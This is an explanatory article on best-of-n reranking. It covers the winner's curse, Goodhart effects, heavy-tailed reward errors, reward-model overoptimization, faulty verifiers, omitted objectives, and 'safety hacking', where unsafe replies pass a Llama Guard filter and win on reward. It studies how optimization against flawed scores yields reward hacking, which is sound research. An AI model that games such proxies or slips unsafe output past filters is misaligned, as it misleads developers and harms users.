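$$U(a) - Q(a) \;\ge\; U(b) - Q(b).$$

The right-hand side is the error on a candidate chosen without using the scores, so it averages zero. The error on the winner therefore averages at least zero.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one then often wins on merit. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) Errors that all the candidates share don't add to the curse, since they don't affect which one wins.

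### How much is the winner overrated?

Suppose a reply's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Quality and error contribute equally to the score on average, so a reply that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5.

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. With 16 candidates, the winner's score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50, and its true quality averages 1.25. With 100 candidates, the winner's score averages about 3.55 and its true quality averages 1.77. The overrating and the true quality both increase from 1.25 to 1.77.

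In this example, the chance that the scorer has overrated a reply equals the reply's score percentile. With n candidates, the winner's percentile averages n/(n + 1), so best-of-16 returns an overrated reply 16 times in 17. Quality and error have the same distribution here, so the winner is also better than the base model's average reply 16 times in 17.

For other amounts of noise, let $R$ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores, and $m_n$ the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Then

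$$\text{score} = \sigma m_n, \qquad \text{true quality} = R\,\sigma m_n, \qquad \text{overrating} = (1-R)\,\sigma m_n.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for systems that repeatedly keep the best-measured of several proposed changes, and notes that it matches an equation breeders use to predict the effect of selection. If the error's standard deviation doubles to 2, $R$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the winner of best-of-16 scores 3.95 but is worth only 0.79. A noisier scorer can therefore pick a worse reply and give it a higher score, so the winners' scores are not a reliable way to judge a reranker.

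Smith and Winkler correct for this by moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, which here means halving every score. The adjusted scores are accurate on average, but their ranking is unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same reply. The adjustment can change the winner if some candidates' scores are more reliable than others'. Overrating alone is not a reason to draw fewer candidates, as long as the winner's true quality keeps rising with n.

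### What makes selection harmful?

Selection does harm only if replies near the top of the ranking are worse, on average, than replies a little further down. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise. Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of replies at percentile $u$ of the score. Since the winner's percentile has density $n u^{n-1}$, the average true quality under best-of-n is

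$$V_n = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

If $q$ never falls as $u$ rises, then $V_n$ never falls as $n$ rises. The normal example meets this condition because $q$ always rises with $u$. A very noisy scorer can also meet it, and being right about almost everything does not guarantee that a scorer will.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that $V_n$ has at most as many turning points as $q$, so it can have more than one. For example, if quality dips in the top few percent and recovers in the top 0.1%, $V_n$ can rise, fall and rise again. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that, for any bounded true quality, $V_n$ either moves in one direction or has a single turning point is too strong.

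The simplest way for $q$ to fall is a rare fault. Say that one reply in 1,000 is bad in some way that the scorer misses, and that such a reply always gets the top score. Best-of-n returns a faulty reply whenever at least one turns up among the candidates, which has probability

$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

The table shows the normal example with this fault added. The faulty replies are only as good as an average reply in one version and ten standard deviations worse in the other.

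| n | True quality without the fault | Chance of returning a faulty reply | True quality if faulty replies are worth 0 | True quality if faulty replies are worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 | −5.48 |

The scoring fault hardly matters with 16 candidates, but with 1,000 it decides most of the outcomes. The winner's true quality then falls back towards the base model's average if the fault is harmless, and far below it if the fault is serious.

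### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually test a scorer on ordinary replies, for instance by measuring how often it picks the better of two. But best-of-n depends on the scorer's accuracy on a much smaller group, the replies it scores highest. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the winners come from the highest-scoring 1% of the base model's replies, and with 1,000 candidates almost all of them do.

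One scorer has the normal error from the example, so its mean squared error is 1 and it picks the better of two random replies 75% of the time. A second scorer is perfect except that it gives ten extra points to one reply in 1,000, always a reply of average quality. Its mean squared error is 0.1, and it picks the better reply 99.9% of the time. With 100 candidates, the second scorer returns better replies, worth 2.27 on average against 1.77 for the first. With 1,000 candidates, it returns worse replies, worth 1.19 on average against 2.29 for the first.

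A test could easily miss the second scorer's fault, because a random sample of 200 replies has an 82% chance of containing no faulty reply. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove more generally that if two scorers have the same $q$ except in the top fraction $\delta$, their results under best-of-n differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of possible quality. The bound uses the rare-fault formula again, so a defect in the top $\delta$ has little effect until n approaches $1/\delta$. For the same reason, good results with 100 candidates don't guarantee good results with 10,000.

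Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how little pairwise accuracy can reveal. They consider problems with right and wrong answers, and suppose that the scores of each group are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and eventually picks wrong answers almost every time. The top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one at roughly

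$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose the scores of correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of wrong answers have a mean of 0. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the scorer prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 73% of the time, and $n^*$ is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, the rate is 71%, and $n^*$ is about 7. An ordinary accuracy test would barely distinguish these two scorers. The formula for $n^*$ is only a rough guide, especially when n is small.

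### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that random scoring errors can cancel the benefit of selection if very large errors are common enough, even if no particular kind of reply is overrated. This can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions, which are light-tailed.

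Their theorem concerns the average quality of replies whose score is at least $t$. It says that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[\,Q \mid Q + e \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[Q],$$

so that replies with extremely high scores are no better than the base model's average reply. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- True quality $Q$ and error $e$ are independent.
- $Q$ has a finite mean.
- $e$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, almost all of it usually comes from one of them.
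- The tail of $Q$ is lighter than that of $e$ by a sufficient margin: for some $p>1$, $t^p \Pr(Q>t)/\Pr(e>t)$ goes to zero.

The result carries over to best-of-n, because the winner's distribution is a mixture of such threshold selections, with thresholds that rise as n grows.

An average reply needs an error of 10 to reach a score of 10, while a reply that is two points better needs an error of only 8. If errors are standard normal, the better reply is about 80 million times as likely to reach that score. If instead the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, it is only about twice as likely, and at a threshold of 100 it is only 6% more likely. With errors like these, an extremely high score shows that the error was huge but is almost no evidence of quality.

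Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite result for errors with sufficiently light tails. If these errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, selecting on ever higher scores makes average quality grow without limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues cover an intermediate case, in which quality has an upper limit and the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exactly exponential. Quality then rises to a plateau below its maximum.

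Simulations match the theory. Kwa and colleagues drew up to 65,536 candidates, with quality varying twice as much as error, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 between score and quality. The winner's true quality kept rising when errors were normal, but usually started to decline somewhere between 100 and 1,000 candidates when errors were heavy-tailed. With the most extreme distribution, it never rose noticeably above the average. The decline can also come very late. In simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues, quality had not declined by 512 candidates with one mildly heavy-tailed error distribution, although it must eventually return to the average.

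Kwa and colleagues' main result is that in RLHF with heavy-tailed scores, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence by occasionally writing an enormously overrated reply. Best-of-n cannot do this, since it makes no reply more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a class of heavy-tailed scores that excludes power laws, the winner's average score grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. This bound applies only to the score, so the winner's true quality can still fall back to the average.

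### Falling below the average

Independent errors of this kind can make selection useless in the limit, but not worse than drawing one reply at random. Selection can do worse than a random draw only if the largest errors occur on replies that are worse than average.

Best-of-n can end up choosing bad replies just because the scorer is more erratic on them, even if it does not favour them in general. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and unbiased at every level of quality, but vary most at one level, best-of-n converges to that level as n grows. If the scorer is most erratic on terrible replies, best-of-n therefore ends up returning them, because the highest scores depend more on the spread of the errors than on the average score. In the researchers' simulations, where errors were largest for poor replies, quality clearly turned down in four of six cases, and in the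 worst case it fell below that of a random choice. In one of the failing cases, the scorer still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar example with light-tailed errors. Quality is standard normal, and the scorer makes unbiased errors only on replies within one standard deviation of the average. Selecting on very high scores then returns average replies, because extreme scores usually come from errors. Light-tailed errors are therefore safe for selection only if they are also independent of quality or meet some other condition on where they fall.

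### Where these cases fit in Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height and ability are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest player is probably not the best. The normal example is also of this kind, and its winner is overrated but still a good choice.

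In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal changes at extreme values. The rare fault is an example, since the score is a good guide for 999 replies in 1,000 and misleading for the other one. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate, because there is little sign of it in typical cases.

Independent heavy-tailed errors don't fit neatly into either category, because the cause is ordinary noise, as in regressional Goodhart, but the score stops being informative at the extremes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) instead classifies cases by outcome. Normal errors produce only a weak form of the law. Errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's produce a strong form, and among the top scores, a higher score goes with lower quality.

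The other two kinds depend on why the score and quality are related. In causal Goodhart, selecting for a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it brings no improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, the model being scored manipulates the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to do this.

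### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores from the two open reward models they tested, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat were approximately normal. When each reward model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked normal and Starling's were ambiguous.

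Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail of the scores, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, while adding more than 13 nats of divergence from the original model. The policies in their theorem raise the score far more with far less divergence.

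This evidence is only partly reassuring. Llama's texts began with five random tokens, so they were not replies to real questions. A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about faults rarer than one in several thousand, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues add that a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

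They also had to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, since independent, light-tailed errors should not cause that. They think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, so the replies a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

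## Does true quality fall when more candidates are drawn?

True quality often falls eventually as more candidates are drawn if the scorer is small or its training labels are noisy. It does not necessarily fall at the 4 to 64 candidates that systems such as WebGPT and Sparrow used. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measured quality with another model rather than with human judgments.

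### Letting a large model play the human

Detecting a fall requires precise estimates of quality at many values of n, and human comparisons are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then ran best-of-n with each small scorer and recorded the winners' gold scores.

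The average gold score, measured from the base model's average, closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each scorer.

The first part, $\alpha d$, is the benefit of selection. We would expect this from a scorer with ordinary random errors, because the largest possible gain for normally distributed scores is also proportional to $d$. The second part, $\beta d^2$, is a loss that grows faster than the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this loss to extremal Goodhart, since hard selection tends to pick replies unlike those the scorer was trained on.

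The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The whole gain is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice as far out. Doubling $d$ means quadrupling the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of n, so the decline takes a great many candidates. If the peak happened to be at n = 100, the formula would give these values:

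| n | $d$ | Gain as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 56% |

Best-of-1,000 is no better here than best-of-16 and takes more than 60 times as much computation. It is still much better than a single reply, and quality would not drop back to the base model's average until about 5 million candidates. With a curve like this, a developer who draws more candidates than the peak mostly wastes computation.

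The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000 well. It can't hold for arbitrarily large $d$, because the quality it predicts falls to minus infinity as $d$ grows.

### Better scorers and reinforcement learning

Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak, and both changed smoothly with the number of parameters. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped.

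The size of the base model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its replies were better to begin with. But true quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that scorers with the same average loss on held-out comparisons are equally reliable for selecting replies, regardless of size. This can't be a general rule, because a rare fault in scoring the top candidates can change which one is selected while barely affecting the average loss.

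For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same improvement, and the decline also came at larger divergences. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the small scorer's own score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true quality. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

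### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. They repeated the experiment with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and they trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. To test the scorers, they drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts.

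The peak gain in true quality followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so returns diminish very quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

Their theory treats the problem as choosing from a pool of replies whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL budget of $K$, the gain over the base model is at most

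$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of the pool that could serve as replies to a given prompt. The $K$ in the formula is the familiar limit on how much a given divergence can buy. The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt, and a system cannot expect to do better than the best of those. The smaller limit applies, so extra divergence stops helping once $K$ is around $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n, $K$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, which means that the useful number of candidates grows in proportion to the data. (The formula doesn't tell a developer which n to use, because $p$ is an idealisation that nobody can measure directly.)

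The theory explains the 2022 finding that quality first rises with the square root of the KL divergence. But in the theory, true quality then levels off and never falls. The proof that the limit is achievable uses an ideal scorer, whose score for each reply is its expected quality given the comparisons. Selecting harder on those scores doesn't lower true quality, so any fall must come from differences between a trained scorer and the ideal one.

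The experiments clearly show diminishing returns, but they don't establish the exact form. For the smallest scorer with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ was clearer for the larger scorers. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fit dropped to about 95% or 96%, and $\log M$ did marginally better for the smallest scorer. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% covers only the noise-free labels.

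The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. Every training prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the scorer with 600 comparisons was trained on only two prompts, for a single step, while the one with 300,000 was trained on 1,000 prompts. Some of the improvement attributed to more comparisons may come from a wider range of prompts or from longer training.

### Why there is often only one peak

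The previous two studies fitted curves to data. Khalaf and colleagues instead tried to prove that the curve has at most one turning point.

Recall that $q(u)$ is the average true quality of replies at percentile $u$ of the score, and that $V_n$ is the average true quality under best-of-n. If we let n vary continuously and integrate by parts, the effect of a small increase in n is

$$\frac{dV_n}{dn} = \int_0^1 q'(u)\, u^n\, (-\log u)\, du.$$

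Because the factor $-\log u$ is never negative, percentiles where $q$ rises push $V_n$ up and percentiles where it falls push $V_n$ down. As $n$ grows, $u^n$ shifts the weight towards the top percentiles.

Suppose $q$ rises up to some percentile $u_0$ and falls after it. Dividing the integral by $u_0^n$ keeps its sign and changes the weights to $(u/u_0)^n$. As $n$ increases, these weights shrink below $u_0$ and grow above it. So once the falling part outweighs the rising part, it does so for every larger $n$, and $V_n$ changes direction at most once. The same argument applies if $q$ falls first and then rises.

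Khalaf and colleagues left out the condition that $q$ itself turns at most once, without which the theorem can fail. Their proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. When the condition holds, there are four possible patterns:

| True quality as the score rises | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Improves |
| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls ("reward hacking"), or falls from the start if the peak is low |
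| Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises ("reward grokking"), or rises from the start if the low point is low on the scale |
| Falls throughout | Falls from the start |

In a toy case from the same paper, true quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that the best replies are worth 1. They sit at the 92nd percentile of the score, and the top-scoring reply is worth nothing. The average true quality under best-of-n is then proportional to

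$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)}.$$

In the toy case, the selected reply's average true quality is 0.19 with one candidate. It rises to 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, then falls to 0.32 with 80, 0.19 with 156 and 0.03 with 1,000. It falls far more steeply than in the 2022 experiments because quality in the toy case drops to zero at the top of the ranking.

### What happened with small, noisy scorers

Khalaf and colleagues then looked for these patterns in trained scorers. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters, and a reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences supplied the gold scores. They trained 32 scorers with 44 million parameters each, four for every combination of training set size (10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs) and label noise (none or 25%). Each scorer rated 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all.

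For some scorers, true quality rose and then fell as more candidates were drawn, even with clean labels. The pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels, as in AlpacaFarm, and easier to see when the scorers had less training data.

But more data did not always produce a better curve. For some scorers, true quality fell as soon as the system drew a second candidate, so the best policy was not to rerank. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a scorer trained on little data may give a deceptive early gain, while the errors of one trained on more data may show up immediately. This is speculative, and it is hard to see why more data should make the first few candidates less useful. For a few scorers trained with noisy labels, true quality fell or stayed flat over a long range and then rose sharply at large n. The paper doesn't explain this pattern or count how many of the 32 scorers followed each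 one.

These results show that a bad scorer can make reranking harmful, and that the harm can begin at small n. They are weaker evidence about current systems, whose scorers may be a hundred times larger. The single-peak result is still useful because a developer who knows there is only one peak can search for it, and softer selection can keep quality near it.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

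In code and maths, true quality can be measured without a gold model, because a program either works or doesn't. The scorer is often a test that accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system returns one that passes. With such a test, no candidate can be chosen because of an inflated score, so drawing more candidates affects true quality differently.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Suppose that the base model solves a problem with probability $p$, and that the test accepts a correct answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. One candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, it returns a correct answer with probability

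$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\big(1 - (1-s)^n\big).$$

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and $a/s$ is the chance that a passing candidate is correct. Drawing more candidates raises the bracketed term but doesn't change $a/s$, so the success rate never falls but can't exceed $a/s$. With $p = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the limit is 69%. Best-of-16 already reaches this, although at least one of the 16 candidates is correct 97% of the time.

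Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far drawing more candidates can improve results on programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then checked those programs against much larger sets of hidden tests. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

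Iyengar reports that $f$ rises with the model's ability. This can be consistent with the previous result, because a strong model makes few mistakes but subtle ones. Suppose a weak model solves 30% of problems and the tests accept 10% of its wrong answers, while a strong model solves 90% and the tests accept 30% of its wrong answers. If the tests accept every correct answer, 19% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

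The case for drawing many candidates weakens further when a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and an accepted but faulty program a penalty between 0 and 8. Even when computation was not penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For weak models, the best number could be zero when the penalty was greater than 1.

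The formula shows that extra attempts on a single problem either always help or always hurt. Across a mix of easy and hard problems, they can help at first and then hurt, because easy problems produce an accepted answer early and later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong. Suppose that half the problems are easy ($p = 0.8$) and half are hard ($p = 0.01$), and that the test accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0, the average value is 0.38 with one attempt, 0.43 with two and 0.16 with 100. The share of problems answered correctly keeps rising, from 49% with two attempts to 58% with 100.

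The success rate can fall as more candidates are drawn if the verifier gives graded scores and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Iyengar proves that the rate then approaches the share of correct answers among those at the very top of the score range. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers, depending on whether correct or incorrect answers are more likely to reach the top.

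Other ways of choosing have limits too. On the MATH set of competition problems, taking the most common answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave about 43% accuracy however many candidates it wrote, although the candidates eventually included a correct answer to 98% of the problems. Using several model judges doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On a subset of these problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the limit on success whenever it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. Iyengar found that this happened on the maths problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

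### Would people see the same fall?

The three studies of learned scorers all measured quality with another reward model, which also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a 12-million-parameter scorer ranked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

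These experiments could understate the problem, because the gold model and the small scorers are similar language models and may share errors. If both score long or confident replies too highly, choosing such replies looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. The experiments could also overstate the problem, because many of the scorers were far smaller than those developers would use now.

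The human judgements in AlpacaFarm look more like a plateau than a fall, since best-of-1024 did about as well with crowdworkers as best-of-16.

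## What goes wrong when an objective is mismeasured or missing?

Best-of-n can change an objective that the utility leaves out, and the direction depends on how that objective correlates with the utility. Suppose a utility rewards detail and accuracy but ignores readability, and detailed replies tend to be harder to read. If everything is normally distributed, a reply one standard deviation above average in utility is on average $\rho$ standard deviations above average in readability, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The winner's utility averages $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, so its readability shifts on average by

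$$\rho\, m_n$$

standard deviations. With $\rho = -0.3$, readability falls by 0.31 standard deviations at n = 4, 0.53 at n = 16 and 0.70 at n = 64. With $\rho = +0.3$ it rises by the same amounts, at no extra cost.

The effect on very bad replies is larger than the average suggests. About 2.3% of the base model's replies are more than two standard deviations less readable than average, but with $\rho = -0.3$, best-of-64 returns such a reply about 9% of the time.

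This loss may still be worth accepting. If the developer values a standard deviation of readability $k$ times as much as a standard deviation of the utility, true quality changes by $(1 + k\rho)\,m_n$. With $\rho = -0.3$, selection lowers true quality only if $k$ is above 3.3, and then it does so at every n. Here $\rho$ is the correlation among replies to the same prompt. The correlation across a whole dataset can have the opposite sign, because easy questions tend to get answers that are both more detailed and more readable.

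The loss can be serious when the missing objective is harm, as in the tests where Chittepu and colleagues gave it no weight.

### Objectives that compete for the same resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that leaving out an objective can be disastrous if optimisation continues for long enough. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that covers only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once these are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.

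If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one included in its objective. That minimum might be tolerable. But the paper's main theorem shows that true utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall low enough and moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, the second condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much true utility is compact. Diminishing returns, together with resource requirements that do not vanish, are enough to meet it.

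Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the others are at zero.

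These assumptions only partly fit reranking. Objectives compete within a reply of limited length, since a paragraph of warnings takes space from the instructions. But many candidates fall short on every objective, and a better one can improve on measured and unmeasured objectives together. The competition may appear only among the best candidates, which have little room left to improve on everything at once. A developer who measured $\rho$ on ordinary replies could then find a positive correlation and still lose readability at large n.

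Best-of-n also limits how far an omitted objective can fall, because it makes no reply more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model leaves out all warnings in one reply in 1,000, best-of-64 returns such a reply at most 6.4% of the time. A reranker starts again from the same base model on every prompt, whereas the machine in the theorem continues from the state it has reached. Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own highest-scoring replies would be closer to the theorem.

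Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding the omitted attributes constant can avoid the loss, though this is hard without knowing what they are. Another solution is to keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. Each step then improves true utility if the machine wastes no resources and moves only a little between revisions. A reranker suits this approach because its weights are easy to edit, but someone still has to notice which attributes are missing.

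### When unsafe replies pass the filter

A safety filter makes safety an omitted objective among the candidates that pass it. Their safety scores no longer affect the ranking, so the remaining scores decide between safe replies and any unsafe ones the filter missed. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto analysed this problem in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (August 2026). They use the term "safety hacking" for cases where a system returns an unsafe reply that passed the filter.

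The problem can be divided into contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of unsafe replies among those that pass. Amplification is the further increase in risk from ranking the passing replies by reward instead of picking one at random.

For a score $t$, let $A(t)$ be the probability that a single draw from the base model is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above $t$. Let $B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The system certainly returns an unsafe reply if at least one unsafe candidate passes with a reward above $t$ and no safe one does, so

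$$P(\text{unsafe reply}) \;\ge\; (1-A(t))^n - (1-A(t)-B(t))^n.$$

Suppose 1% of the base model's replies are unsafe, pass the filter, and have a higher reward than any safe reply that passes. Then there is a $t$ with $A(t) = 0$ and $B(t) = 0.01$, and the bound becomes the rare-fault formula, $1 - 0.99^n$. The probability of returning an unsafe reply is 0.63 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 500.

As the number of candidates $n$ grows, the probability of selecting an unsafe reply can approach 1 even if the unsafe replies don't outscore every safe one. This happens if, for some rising series of thresholds $t_n$, the expected number of safe candidates above the threshold, $nA(t_n)$, goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, $nB(t_n)$, grows without limit. That is, the scores of unsafe replies need a heavier upper tail than those of safe ones. If reward errors are normally distributed,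 a larger spread of errors on unsafe replies is enough, even if their average reward is lower.

Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which a filter correctly rejects 60% of replies, passes 39% that are safe, and wrongly passes 1% that are unsafe. Among the replies that pass, the safe ones have an average reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the unsafe ones have an average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. Unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. The increase is slow at first, since the same assumptions imply about 10% with 64 candidates and about 70% with 1,000. When both groups had a standard deviation of 0.2, unsafe selections had disappeared by 32 candidates.

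### The experiment with Llama Guard

To test whether language models behave this way, Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from collections of harmful requests and drew 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They filtered the replies with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and ranked those that passed with a reward model called Beaver. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project to label which replies were really unsafe. They then repeated the ranking with another reward model, Skywork, on the same replies and filter decisions.

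An unsafe reply can win because only unsafe candidates passed the filter, or because an unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones. The percentages below exclude cases in which no candidate passed. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

| | n = 1 | n = 256, Beaver | n = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe replies passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe reply outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
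| All unsafe selections | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Drawing more candidates made it much more likely that at least one safe reply passed. Beaver's ranking more than cancelled this benefit, while Skywork's preserved some of it. As the number of candidates grew, Beaver's score for its top-ranked reply rose, but GPT-5-mini, which graded the replies for both safety and helpfulness, gave those top-ranked replies lower marks.

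Beaver comes from the Safe RLHF project, which trained its reward model on helpfulness and a separate cost model on harm. Beaver may therefore give a reply a higher score for carrying out a harmful request, which would explain the difference. A developer who pairs a pure helpfulness score with a safety filter relies entirely on the filter for safety.

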